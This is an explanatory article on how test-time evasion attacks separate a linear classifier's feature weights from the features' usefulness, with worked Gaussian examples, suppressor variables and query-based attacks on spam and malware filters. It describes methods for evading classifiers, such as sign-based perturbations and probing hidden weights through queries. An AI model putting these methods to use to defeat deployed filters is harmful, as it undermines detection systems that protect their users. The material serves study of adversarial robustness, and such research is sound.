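# Feature weights of linear classifiers when an adversary changes the test data

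## Linear classifiers, their weights and the test-time adversary

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of numbers called features. For example, the features of an email might be how often certain words occur, and those of a loan application might include income and existing debt. The classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed number, called the feature's weight, adds up the products, and picks a class based on whether the sum is positive or negative. Anyone with access to the model can look at the weights, and people commonly take a large weight as a sign that the feature matters.

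That reading assumes, usually implicitly, that future inputs will arise in the same way as the training inputs. Spammers, malware authors and some loan applicants break this assumption by changing their inputs to get the answer they want. A feature with a large weight may then become useless or even misleading, although the classifier has not changed.

### From scores to weights

Each feature i has a value x_i and a weight w_i. The score of an input is the weighted sum w·x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + …. The true label y is +1 for one class (spam, say) and −1 for the other, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score. The margin, y(w·x), is the score multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

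A linear classifier with weights 0.8 and 0.6 gives the input (2, −0.5) a score of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 1.3. The margin is also 1.3 if the input's label is +1, and −1.3 if the label is −1.

Doubling every weight doubles every margin but changes no prediction. Dividing a margin by the Euclidean length of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a normalised margin, which doesn't depend on the weights' scale. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) interprets the smallest normalised margin in a dataset as the size of the smallest change that would make the classifier err on one of its examples. In the two-feature case, the weights have length 1, so the straight-line distance from the input to the boundary between the classes is 1.3 units.

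Standard training chooses the weights that minimise the average loss on unaltered training data. The loss is a penalty that depends on the margin m. Training algorithms minimise this smoother penalty instead of the number of errors because a slight change to a weight usually leaves that number unchanged. Logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. At a margin of 1.3, the logistic loss is 0.24 and the hinge loss is 0; at −1.3, they are 1.54 and 2.3.

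The usual training method is gradient descent, which often starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. Under logistic loss, each training example changes weight w_i by an amount proportional to y·x_i/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is 0.21 for a margin of 1.3 and 0.79 for a margin of −1.3, so misclassified examples tend to affect the weights most. Under hinge loss, the factor is 1 for every example with a margin below 1 and 0 for the rest.

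At the first step, all margins are zero and all examples have equal influence, so each weight moves in proportion to the average of y·x_i. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, call this average the directed strength of the feature; here it is called label strength, written a_i. The features must be centred between the two classes for label strength to be meaningful. Suppose a word occurs 5 times on average in spam and once in legitimate mail. Subtracting the midpoint, 3, leaves averages of +2 and −2, and the label strength is 2. A feature with the same average in both classes has label strength zero.

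A feature's weight also depends on its units. If income is measured in thousands of euros instead of euros, its weight must be a thousand times larger to give the same score, even though income is no more informative. Analysts therefore standardise features by dividing each by its standard deviation. If the word count has a standard deviation of 4 within each class, dividing by it reduces the word count's label strength from 2 to 0.5. Software commonly divides by the standard deviation over both classes together, which is slightly larger because it includes the gap between them. Without some such scaling, comparing two weights is close to meaningless, and so is a rule that an adversary may change any feature by at most one unit.

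After the first step, the weights start to depend on one another because each margin involves all of them. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling those weights up always lowers it. The weights then grow without limit while their direction converges. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, recount the known result that gradient descent tends towards the max-margin direction, which maximises the smallest normalised margin over the training examples. A few examples near the boundary therefore determine the final direction. If the classes overlap, as they will in the running example below, the loss has a minimum and every example affects where it lies.

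### Attacks before and after training

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, in which the attacker modifies inputs to a model already in use. Evasion is also called a test-time attack.

In *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field, Biggio and Roli describe how spammers evade filters by misspelling words that are common in spam and by padding their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. Xi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity and Computer Vision*, gives the misspelling "Phaxrrmaceutical" as an example. A human reader can still guess the word, but a filter that counts occurrences of "pharmaceutical" misses it. In 2004 and 2005, Dalvi, Lowd, Meek and their colleagues formally studied such attacks on linear spam filters.

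Attackers can also use the same padding to poison the training data. Xi describes a filter that its operators retrain periodically on recent mail. Spammers send messages full of ordinary words. The operators correctly label these messages as spam and use them in the next round of training. The new filter then associates ordinary words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

Poisoning the training data corrupts the classifier's weights and can also corrupt feature selection, the choice of which features to keep. A test-time attack changes only the test data and leaves the weights as training set them, so an analyst who inspects the model afterwards will find no sign of the attack.

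The damage a test-time attack does depends partly on what the attacker knows. The usual, pessimistic assumption is that the attacker knows the weights exactly. Biggio and Roli treat this as a worst-case test and point out that an attacker without such knowledge can often collect similar data and train a substitute classifier to practise on. The assumption seems fairly mild for a linear classifier, because the attacker mostly needs the sign of each weight and a rough idea of its size. A spammer, for example, can guess that "pharmaceutical" counts against a message.

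### Three ways to limit a change

An adversary who could change the input without limit would defeat any classifier, so an analysis needs a budget, which is a limit on how far the altered input may be from the original. The three standard budgets differ in how they measure a change to several features.

- The ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any single feature. Every feature may move by up to ε, all at once.
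- The ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one.
- The ℓ1 budget limits the total change, the sum of the absolute changes over all features. This limit is written B.

The earlier input (2, −0.5) has a margin of 1.3 with weights 0.8 and 0.6. Each budget is now 1, and the adversary wants the margin as low as possible.

| Budget of 1 on | Worst change | Altered input | New margin |
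|---|---|---|---|
| largest change (ℓ∞) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1.5) | −0.1 |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (1.2, −1.1) | 0.3 |
| total change (ℓ1) | (−1, 0) | (1, −0.5) | 0.5 |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, moving one feature doesn't limit how far the other can move, so the adversary moves both as far as allowed, and only the signs of the weights determine the direction. Under the Euclidean budget, moving one feature further leaves less room to move the other, and the adversary does best by moving each in proportion to its weight. Under a limit on total change, the adversary moves only the feature with the larger weight, where each unit of change has the most effect. Only the ℓ∞ adversary flips the prediction in this example.

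That comparison is not quite fair, though, because a budget of 1 permits larger changes under ℓ∞ than under the other norms. The change (−1, −1) has a largest component of 1, but its Euclidean length is 1.41 and the absolute values of its components sum to 2. The gap widens with the number of features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying the Euclidean budget by √d, where d is the number of features. This makes the overall lengths comparable, but the adversaries are still not equivalent because they move in different directions.

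Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, instead limit the number of features that the adversary may change and let those features take any value. All of these limits treat every feature alike, but a real attacker can change some features more easily than others. Adding a harmless word to a spam message takes almost no effort, while removing the link that the message exists to deliver defeats its purpose. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, acknowledge that the right set of permitted changes depends on the domain.

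A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of its predictions that are correct on unaltered test data. Its accuracy under attack is the share that remain correct after the adversary makes the worst change a fixed budget allows. Robust training, also called adversarial training, minimises the average loss after such changes instead of before them.

### What a weight can be trusted to do

People who call a weight reliable may mean quite different things by it. Suppose a filter gives the word "pharmaceutical" a weight of 0.8.

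A feature's weight accurately describes the model's arithmetic. If the weight is 0.8, raising the feature by one unit while holding the others fixed raises the score by 0.8. This is true for every input, whether or not an adversary has changed it. The adversary relies on this, since the weights show which changes will lower the score.

A weaker interpretation is that the weight describes only an association in the training data. In that sample, given the other features in the model, a high count of this word was associated with spam. This interpretation can be wrong for ordinary statistical reasons, such as too little data or several features carrying the same information. But a test-time attack cannot make it false, because it concerns only a fixed set of past mail.

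People also use weights as forecasts. An analyst who keeps the ten features with the largest weights, or who tells a manager that the filter "works by" spotting certain words, expects those features to keep separating the classes. Once spammers misspell a word, its count in their messages falls to the level normal in legitimate mail. The weight of 0.8 is still correct as arithmetic and still describes last year's mail accurately, but the forecast fails because the feature no longer helps. Tsipras and colleagues describe a pool of features that predict the label very well on clean data but are "extremely unreliable in the presence of an adversary".

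### A running example

A small artificial dataset lets us compare the effects of different adversaries. It adapts a dataset by Tsipras and colleagues in which one feature agrees with the label most of the time (95%, for instance) and many others are each only weakly correlated with it. Here all features are Gaussian, which keeps the calculations short.

The label y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and there are 26 features. Given the label, feature i follows a normal distribution with mean y·a_i and variance 1, with independent noise in each feature. The label strength a_i is 1.0 for the one strong feature and 0.2 for each of the 25 weak ones. Predicting the label from the sign of a single feature is right 84.1% of the time for the strong feature but only 57.9% for a weak one.

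To find the clean accuracy of any set of weights, look at the margin. It is the sum of the terms w_i·(y·x_i), and each y·x_i is normal with mean a_i and variance 1. The margin is therefore normal too, with mean Σw_i·a_i and variance Σw_i². The prediction is right when the margin is positive, which happens with probability

Φ( Σw_i·a_i / √(Σw_i²) ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) derives the same expression for a balanced mixture of two Gaussians. Rescaling the weights leaves the fraction unchanged, so only their direction matters. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the fraction is largest when the weights are proportional to the label strengths.

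With a strong weight of 1.0 and 25 weak weights of 0.2 each, the mean margin is 1.0² + 25 × 0.2² = 1 + 1 = 2. The variance is also 2, so the mean divided by the standard deviation is 2/√2 = √2 ≈ 1.41. Clean accuracy is therefore Φ(√2), or 92.1%.

Standard training finds this direction if it has enough data. For weight vectors of a given length, the spread of the margin is fixed. Turning the vector towards the label strengths shifts the whole margin distribution upwards, which lowers the average of any loss that falls as the margin grows. Logistic loss also sets the scale of the weights to twice the label strengths, which gives 2.0 for the strong feature and 0.4 for each weak one. The weights are proportional to the label strengths here because the noise is independent and equal across features. Delgosha and colleagues give the general rule, in which the best weights for clean data are the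 label strengths multiplied by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix, so a feature's weight also depends on its correlations with the others.

One alternative is to use sparse weights, which are mostly zero or close to it. The extreme case here uses only the strong feature and has an accuracy of 84.1%. Another is to use even weights, which have similar sizes across many features. Giving all 26 features the same weight yields an accuracy of Φ(6/√26), or 88.0%. The 25 weak features without the strong one also reach 84.1%, because together they contribute exactly as much to the mean margin as the strong feature does. But they require far more weight to do so. In the best clean classifier, their weights add up to 5.0, compared with 1.0 for the strong feature.

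No other method would exceed 92.1% accuracy on this data. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) use the same Gaussian model in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* and note that, for balanced classes, the linear rule with weights proportional to the class means has the smallest error of any classifier, linear or not. The remaining 7.9% error comes from noise in the features and would occur without an adversary.

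## What a weight says about a feature before anyone interferes

In the running example, ranking the features by weight puts them in the right order because their noise is equal and independent. Real data rarely meet these conditions, and in one synthetic experiment random features got larger weights than predictive ones. The table shows how three changes to the example affect the weights with no adversary present.

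| Version of the data | Weight of the strong feature | Weight of each weak feature | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.4 | 92.1% |
| Strong feature in units one-tenth the size | 0.2 | 0.4 | 92.1% |
| Eight copies of the strong feature | 0.25 per copy | 0.4 | 92.1% |
| Extra feature, unrelated to the label, that shares noise with the strong one | 5.6 (extra feature: −4.4) | 0.4 | 97.4% |

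### Units

In the second row of the table, a change of units alone puts the strong feature below all 25 weak ones. Standardising the features fixes this, but it also changes what the weights measure. Suppose a feature is 1 if an email contains a certain rare word and 0 otherwise, and its weight is 3, so the word raises an email's score by 3. If 1% of emails contain the word, the feature's standard deviation is about 0.1 and its standardised weight is about 0.3. A common word that appears in half of all emails and has a weight of 1 gets a standardised weight of 0.5. Both rankings are valid, since the rare word has more effect on the score of an email that contains it, and the common word accounts for more of the variation in scores across all emails.

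Units can also affect the predictions, because many training programs penalize large weights. A feature recorded in small numbers needs a larger weight to have the same influence as one recorded in large numbers.

### Correlated features

If the data contain eight identical copies of the strong feature, the score depends only on the sum of their weights. Any eight weights that add up to 2.0 fit the data equally well. Gradient descent from zero makes the same update to every copy, so each ends up with an eighth of the total. A penalty on squared weights also favours an even split, because eight weights of 0.25 have squares that sum to 0.5, while a single weight of 2.0 has a square of 4. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for every split without negative weights, so the split depends on details of the software. An analyst might therefore see a weight of 2.0, 0.25 or 0 on the same column,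 although the classifier makes the same predictions each time.

Near-copies are more common, such as income according to a tax return and income according to bank statements. The data favour a particular split of the weight between them, but only weakly. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.98, the least-squares estimate of the difference between their weights varies about ten times as much from sample to sample as the estimate of their sum, so most of the weight may fall on the tax return in one sample and on the bank statements in the next. Kia (2016), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding*, argues that high correlations make maps of classifier weights in brain imaging hard to read.

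### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable carries no information about the label by itself but receives weight because it helps cancel noise in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by subtracting the part of a patient's blood pressure that age explains. Age therefore gets a nonzero weight.

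The last row of the table has a suppressor, and two features are enough to derive its weight. Let x_1 be the strong feature, equal to the label y plus noise, and let x_2 consist only of noise. Both noises have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Now consider the score x_1 − c·x_2. Its mean in each class is y whatever the value of c, because x_2 averages zero in both classes. Its variance within a class is

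1 − 1.6c + c²,

which is smallest at c = 0.8, where it equals 0.36. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, and accuracy rises from Φ(1) = 84.1% to Φ(1/0.6) = 95.2%. The best classifier therefore gives x_2 a weight of −0.8 times that of x_1. Logistic loss sets the scale, with weights of 5.56 and −4.44. The suppressor's weight is eleven times the size of a weak feature's, even though the weak feature predicts the label and the suppressor does not.

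In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) construct a case in which the suppressor gets twice the weight of the informative feature. This is partly because the features have different scales, with a noise standard deviation of 0.39 for the suppressor and 1.01 for the informative feature. Dividing each feature by the standard deviation of its noise reduces the ratio of the weights to 0.77. But if several informative features contain the same noise, a suppressor can get a larger weight than any of them even on a common scale.

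Whether a suppressor is important depends on what "important" means. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that a suppressor depends on the label once the other feature is known. A high x_1 is better evidence for the positive class if x_2 shows that the noise was low. The suppressor therefore helps someone who wants accurate predictions, but it can mislead someone looking for causes or correlates of a disease.

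### Turning weights into patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues describe a weight vector as a filter that extracts the label from the features. Researchers often want the reverse, a description of how strongly each feature reflects the quantity that the classifier extracts. Haufe and colleagues call this description an activation pattern.

One can find the pattern by writing each feature as a multiple of the score plus a remainder uncorrelated with the score. The multiple is then the feature's covariance with the score divided by the score's variance. That variance is the same for every feature, so the pattern is proportional to the covariances, which one can compute by multiplying the features' covariance matrix by the weights.

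In the two-feature example, the covariance of the suppressor x_2 with the score is 5.56 × 0.8 − 4.44 × 1, which is zero up to rounding, so x_2 drops out of the pattern. For x_1, whose total variance is 2 (1 from the noise and 1 from the label), the covariance is 5.56 × 2 − 4.44 × 0.8 ≈ 7.6. In the full running example, the pattern is exactly proportional to the label strengths, and with eight copies of the strong feature, each copy gets the full value. Like weights, patterns depend on the units of the features. Recording a feature in numbers ten times larger makes its weight ten times smaller and its pattern value ten times larger.

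Haufe and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a strong distractor partly overlapped with the signal. The weights of a logistic classifier had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties on the weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, but still left large weights where there was no signal. The computed patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

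For a classifier fitted by least squares, the pattern is proportional to each feature's covariance with the label, which anyone can calculate without training a classifier. A pattern thus mainly describes the data and shows little about how the classifier uses them, a limitation that the method's inventors acknowledge.

Later tests mostly support the method, with a similar qualification. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) compared it with popular explanation methods on 100 simulated sets of small images. When the signal was strong, patterns separated the label-related pixels from the rest almost perfectly. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures the increase in errors, levelled off at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the benchmark counts a pixel as important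 if it is statistically associated with the label, which is what a pattern estimates, so it would penalize a method for marking a useful suppressor as important.

Patterns also seem fairly reproducible in large samples. *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability* (Chen, Ooi and colleagues, 2023) found fair to excellent agreement between patterns from separate halves of the data with about 2,600 participants. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models by applying it to a linear approximation around each input.

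In the main reply, *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) argue that the original examples had unusually weak signals. They split recordings from electrodes in a resting patient's brain into two arbitrary conditions and added an artificial signal to some electrodes in one condition. Electrodes without the signal received misleadingly high weights mainly when the signal was weak, and seldom ranked among the top ten.

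This is only partly reassuring. In the derivation above, the suppressor's relative weight of −0.8 does not depend on signal strength. Results were probably better with strong signals because the classifiers could separate the conditions without much noise cancellation. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also did not vary the correlations between electrodes, which determine how useful a suppressor is. They concede that it is hard to know which of their simulated cases a real dataset resembles.

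### Small p-values and large effects

Statistical software often prints a p-value beside each weight. This is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true weight were zero. A large effect or a large sample can make the p-value small.

A feature with a label strength of 0.02 predicts the label correctly 50.8% of the time. If its noise has variance 1, the estimate of its label strength from n emails has a standard error of 1/√n. With 40,000 emails the standard error is 0.005, so the estimate will typically be about four standard errors from zero, for a p-value of 0.00006. The strong feature, measured on only nine emails, has a standard error of 0.33 and will typically be three standard errors from zero, for a p-value of 0.003, so the nearly useless feature looks more significant. Tests on weights have the same problem. They also don't screen out suppressors,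 because the true weights of suppressors are not zero. In the simulations by Haufe and colleagues, the misleading weights were stable enough across datasets to pass such a test.

Some recent tests judge a feature by its effect on predictions instead of by its coefficient. In *AICO*, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026) propose one that works for any trained model. For each test case, they replace the feature's value with a reference value, such as its average in the training data, and record how much the model's loss rises. If the feature does not help, the loss should rise in at most about half of the cases. They compute an exact p-value from the number of rises with a sign test, which works like a test of whether a coin is fair. The median rise measures the effect size. Because the method needs no retraining, it ran more than a thousand times faster than the three rival tests in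 their comparison.

For a linear classifier with logistic loss, setting a centred feature to zero removes the term w_i·y·x_i from the margin, so the loss rises exactly when that term was positive. AICO's p-value therefore depends on the sign of the weight but not on its size. In the running example, the loss rises in 84.1% of cases for the strong feature and 57.9% for a weak one, the same as their accuracies when used alone. For the suppressor it rises in half of the cases, so AICO would usually find it insignificant, although masking it in the two-feature classifier lowers accuracy from 95.2% to 84.1%. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that measures based on the average loss of accuracy do flag suppressors. AICO would also flag the suppressor x_2 in a regression where x_1 − x_2 equals the target exactly, because masking x_2 could then only add error.

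Giesecke and colleagues tried their test on synthetic data with 19 features, 12 of which affected the outcome. In ten runs with a neural network, it found all 12 every time and never flagged the other seven. The three rival tests also found all 12, but at the 5% level each raised between two and five false alarms in 70 chances. A properly calibrated test would raise about 3.5 on average, so these false alarms are little evidence against them.

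The effect sizes depend on the reference value. AICO ranked a yes-or-no feature first, while eight other measures ranked it sixth or seventh. AICO swaps yes and no, which is a bigger change than moving a continuous feature to its average.

Among 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders, past repayment, marital status, sex and age were all significant predictors of default at the 1% level. But the effects of the last three were at least ten times smaller than those of repayment history. It therefore helps to report effect sizes as well as significance, since a list of significant features would have hidden this difference.

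### What a weight is still good for

Weights remain useful for explaining individual decisions. A lender can break an applicant's score into the products w_i·x_i and see which features brought it below the threshold. This breakdown describes the calculation exactly, but it doesn't explain why the applicant might default.

Weights can also rank features by their association with the label if the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, and an analyst can check both conditions before relying on the ranking. When a few features are near-copies of one another, on the same scale and positively correlated, the sum of their weights is much more stable than any single weight.

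If a feature's weight is exactly zero, the operator can stop collecting the feature without changing any prediction. The feature may still be informative, since another column may contain the same information. A non-zero weight needs more careful interpretation, especially on an attribute such as sex or race, because the classifier may be using the attribute either to predict the outcome or to remove irrelevant differences from another measurement. The weight alone cannot distinguish these cases, but the feature's covariance with the label can help.

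## How an attack separates a feature's weight from its usefulness

In the running example, a feature's weight is a good guide to its usefulness as long as nobody alters the inputs. An adversary can make it a poor guide with small changes to the inputs, even though the weights stay the same. Moving every feature by 0.3, less than a third of the standard deviation of its noise, lowers accuracy from 92.1% to 55.6%.

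### The worst change to an input

Suppose the adversary may add a change δ_i to each feature, up or down, as long as no change is larger than ε. The margin of the altered input is

y·Σw_i(x_i + δ_i) = y(w·x) + Σ y·w_i·δ_i.

The first term on the right is the original margin. Each term in the second sum involves only one feature, so the adversary can minimise them one at a time. The lowest possible value of y·w_i·δ_i is −ε|w_i|, and the adversary reaches it with

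δ_i = −y·ε·sign(w_i).

For a spam message (y = +1), the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative weight, each by the full ε. The margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and ε = 1, a margin of 1.3 becomes 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1, as in the earlier table. *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) derives the same limit on this drop from Hölder's inequality, by which a weighted sum of changes cannot exceed the largest change times the sum of the absolute weights.

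The worst change depends on the weights and the label, but not on the input itself. A spammer can therefore work it out once and apply it to every message. It also lowers every margin by the same amount, so in the Gaussian example the whole distribution of margins moves down without changing shape. Accuracy under attack is

Φ( (Σw_i·a_i − ε·Σ|w_i|) / √(Σw_i²) ),

which is the earlier formula with the lost margin subtracted from the mean. Dobriban and colleagues make the same subtraction in their analysis of this model.

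### The lost margin, feature by feature

On clean data, feature i adds w_i·a_i to the mean margin. If the label strength is positive and the weight has the right sign, this equals |w_i|·a_i. The attack takes away ε|w_i|, which leaves

|w_i|·(a_i − ε).

Under attack, a feature's average contribution to the right answer is positive when its label strength a_i exceeds the budget ε and negative when ε exceeds a_i. The weight affects only the size of this contribution, so when it is negative, a larger weight does more harm.

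The table applies this to the running example with its standard weights, 2.0 for the strong feature and 0.4 for each weak one. The standard deviation of the margin is 2.83 in every row.

| Budget ε | Strong feature's contribution | Contribution of all 25 weak features | Mean margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 92.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 83.9% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 71.4% |
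| 0.3 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 55.6% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 38.9% |

At a budget of 0.3, the adversary removes 3.6 of the 4.0 units of mean margin, 0.6 through the strong feature and 3.0 through the weak features. The weak features supplied only half of the clean signal but hold ten of the twelve units of absolute weight. Under attack, the sign of a single weak feature agrees with the label 46.0% of the time, down from 57.9%, while the sign of the strong feature agrees 75.8% of the time, down from 84.1%. The strong feature alone would therefore do much better than the full classifier, and robust training shifts weight toward it.

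A feature can also lower accuracy when its average contribution is zero or slightly positive, because it adds noise. At ε = 0.2, the weak features contribute zero on average, but the full classifier reaches only 71.4% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the strong feature alone. In this example, the weak features start to lower accuracy at an ε of about 0.13, when each still points to the right class more than half the time.

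Suppressors are the opposite case, because the split by feature makes them look purely harmful. A suppressor adds nothing to the mean margin on clean data, and an attack on it lowers the margin by ε|w_i|. But it also cancels noise, which the split leaves out, so the split alone can't show whether a feature is useful. In the two-feature example from the previous section, a budget of 0.3 reduces accuracy from 95.2% to 77.8%, slightly above the 75.8% that the informative feature would achieve alone under the same attack. Including the suppressor lowers accuracy only when the budget exceeds one third.

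### Why many small changes add up

If the example had 100 weak features instead of 25, clean accuracy would rise to 98.7%, while accuracy at ε = 0.3 would fall to 28.0%. MIT's *lecture 11* explains that a small change to each input can shift a linear model's output a lot when there are many inputs, because the sum of the absolute weights is then usually large. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) describes a related effect in a classifier that weights its features equally, where adding weakly correlated features increasingly dilutes the one strong feature.

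The changes add up only because the adversary coordinates them. If every feature in the original example moved up or down by 0.3 at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and accuracy would be about 91%. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove a version of this for changes measured by Euclidean length. To cause a misclassification by a linear classifier with d features, random noise has to be larger than the smallest successful attack by a factor proportional to √d. Testing a classifier with random noise is therefore a poor way to predict its accuracy under attack.

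Fawzi and colleagues also show that a classifier with perfect accuracy on clean data can still be easy to fool. They construct small images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, then brighten every pixel of the vertical-line images by a tiny amount a and darken every pixel of the horizontal-line images by the same amount. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels and compares the total with a threshold is always right. But an adversary can bring a vertical-line image to the decision boundary by darkening each pixel by a, which can be too small to see. No other linear classifier that gets every image right is harder to fool on average, measured by the Euclidean size of the change needed. The pixel-summing classifier's weights are all equal, which accurately reflects that it uses brightness and ignores the direction of the line.

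### When the top-ranked feature fails first

In the running example, the feature with the largest weight also best withstands the attack, but this is not always the case. A spam filter might have two features, each the rate of one word per thousand words of text, measured from the midpoint between the classes. The first word's rate varies little within each class and differs little between spam and legitimate mail, while the second's varies widely within each class and differs more between them.

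| | Steady word | Variable word |
|---|---|---|
| Label strength | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Standard weight | 10 | 2 |
| Contribution to mean margin, clean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Contribution at ε = 0.3 | −1.0 | 1.4 |

With independent noise, logistic loss gives each feature a weight of twice its label strength divided by its noise variance. The steady word has the smaller variance, so its weight is five times the variable word's. This large weight is justified on clean data, where each word alone predicts the label correctly 84.1% of the time. But the feature with the largest weight is also the first to become misleading under attack. Here, the steady word alone would be right 30.9% of the time and the variable word 75.8%.

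Together the two words have an accuracy of 92.1% on clean data and 55.6% at ε = 0.3. These match the accuracies in the running example because the steady word has the same mean (0.2) and standard deviation (0.2) as the average of that example's 25 weak features. A single precise feature with a small gap between the classes is therefore as fragile as many noisy features with the same gap.

The steady word ranks first here because the comparison uses raw weights. If the analyst divides each feature by the standard deviation of its noise, both weights become 2.0, but this only removes the steady word's lead. If its noise had a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.2, the steady word would rank first on the standardised scale too, and it would still turn harmful at the same budget of 0.2.

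The scale used to measure the budget does matter. A change of 0.3 occurrences per thousand words is 0.3 standard deviations for the variable word but 1.5 for the steady one. If the adversary could instead move each feature by 0.3 of its own standard deviation, both words would keep 70% of their contribution and accuracy would be 83.9%. A limit in raw units seems more realistic for a spammer, who has to add or remove actual words regardless of how much their frequency normally varies.

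### What the adversary has to know

Under a per-feature budget, the adversary needs the true label, which spammers know for their own messages, and the sign of each weight. The attack can work even if the adversary guesses some of the signs wrong. In the running example, a budget of 0.3 still reduces accuracy to 71.4% when the adversary moves the strong feature and 20 of the 25 weak ones the right way but the other five the wrong way.

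Some systems reveal the weights outright. Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware, adds up the weights of the features present in an app. As *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes, Drebin explains each decision by listing the most suspicious or most benign features it found, with their weights. This list helps an analyst check the decision, but it would also show a malware author which features to change.

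If the weights are secret, the adversary can try to learn about them from the filter's decisions. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who can submit messages and see only whether each one passes. The attacker's goal is to get a message through with few changes to the original sales pitch, rather than to copy the filter.

How much an attacker can learn about the weights by querying the classifier depends on the type of feature. When features can take any value, Lowd and Meek prove that an attacker can estimate all the relative weights as precisely as desired with a manageable number of queries. When features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present, finding out whether a particular word could ever affect the decision can be computationally intractable. The attacker can still find a message that gets past the classifier with at most twice the minimum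 number of changes, so hiding the weights doesn't necessarily make evasion much harder.

Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could add or disguise only words from an ordinary English word list. In a typical successful run, the spammer changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the word list, and this number was within 17% of the minimum needed. The filter with more large weights was easier to evade because each change to a heavily weighted word had a larger effect on the message's score.

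The attack had practical weaknesses. The typical run needed between about 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, which a mail provider might well notice. Lowd and Meek note, however, that domain knowledge can reduce the number considerably. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer never found a usable starting point. The filters also stayed fixed, while a real provider would probably retrain them.

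*Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) measured how well an attacker can copy a whole model. Copies trained on a logistic regression model's outputs for 10,000 queries matched the original's predictions on 95–96% of handwritten digits and 94–95% of news articles, but on only 71–73% of small colour photographs. The queries came from the model's own training data, which a real attacker would rarely have. Matching predictions also do not guarantee similar weights, because different weights can produce nearly the same predictions when features are correlated.

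### Linear models under attack in practice

The same study attacked linear models directly. It trained them on up to 15,000 images of handwritten digits, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, and let the adversary change every pixel by up to ε. Logistic regression correctly classified 91.3% of unaltered images. Its accuracy dropped to 77.3% at ε = 0.02, 31.9% at ε = 0.05 and 1.9% at ε = 0.1. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which uses a form of hinge loss, started at 90.5% and fell to 10.7% at ε = 0.05. Each result averages only three training runs, but the declines are far larger than the differences between runs.

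Researchers usually carry out such attacks with one of two methods. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by ε in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and keeps the total change to each feature within ε. For a linear classifier with two classes, the single step produces the worst change derived above, so further steps cannot improve on it. With ten digits, the worst change depends on which wrong digit the adversary aims for, so the two methods can give different results. Against the SVM at ε = 0.05, the supposedly stronger multi-step attack left accuracy at 14.3%, higher than the 10.7% after a single step. The multi-step attack failed to find the worst change, so the lower figure is the better estimate of the model's robustness.

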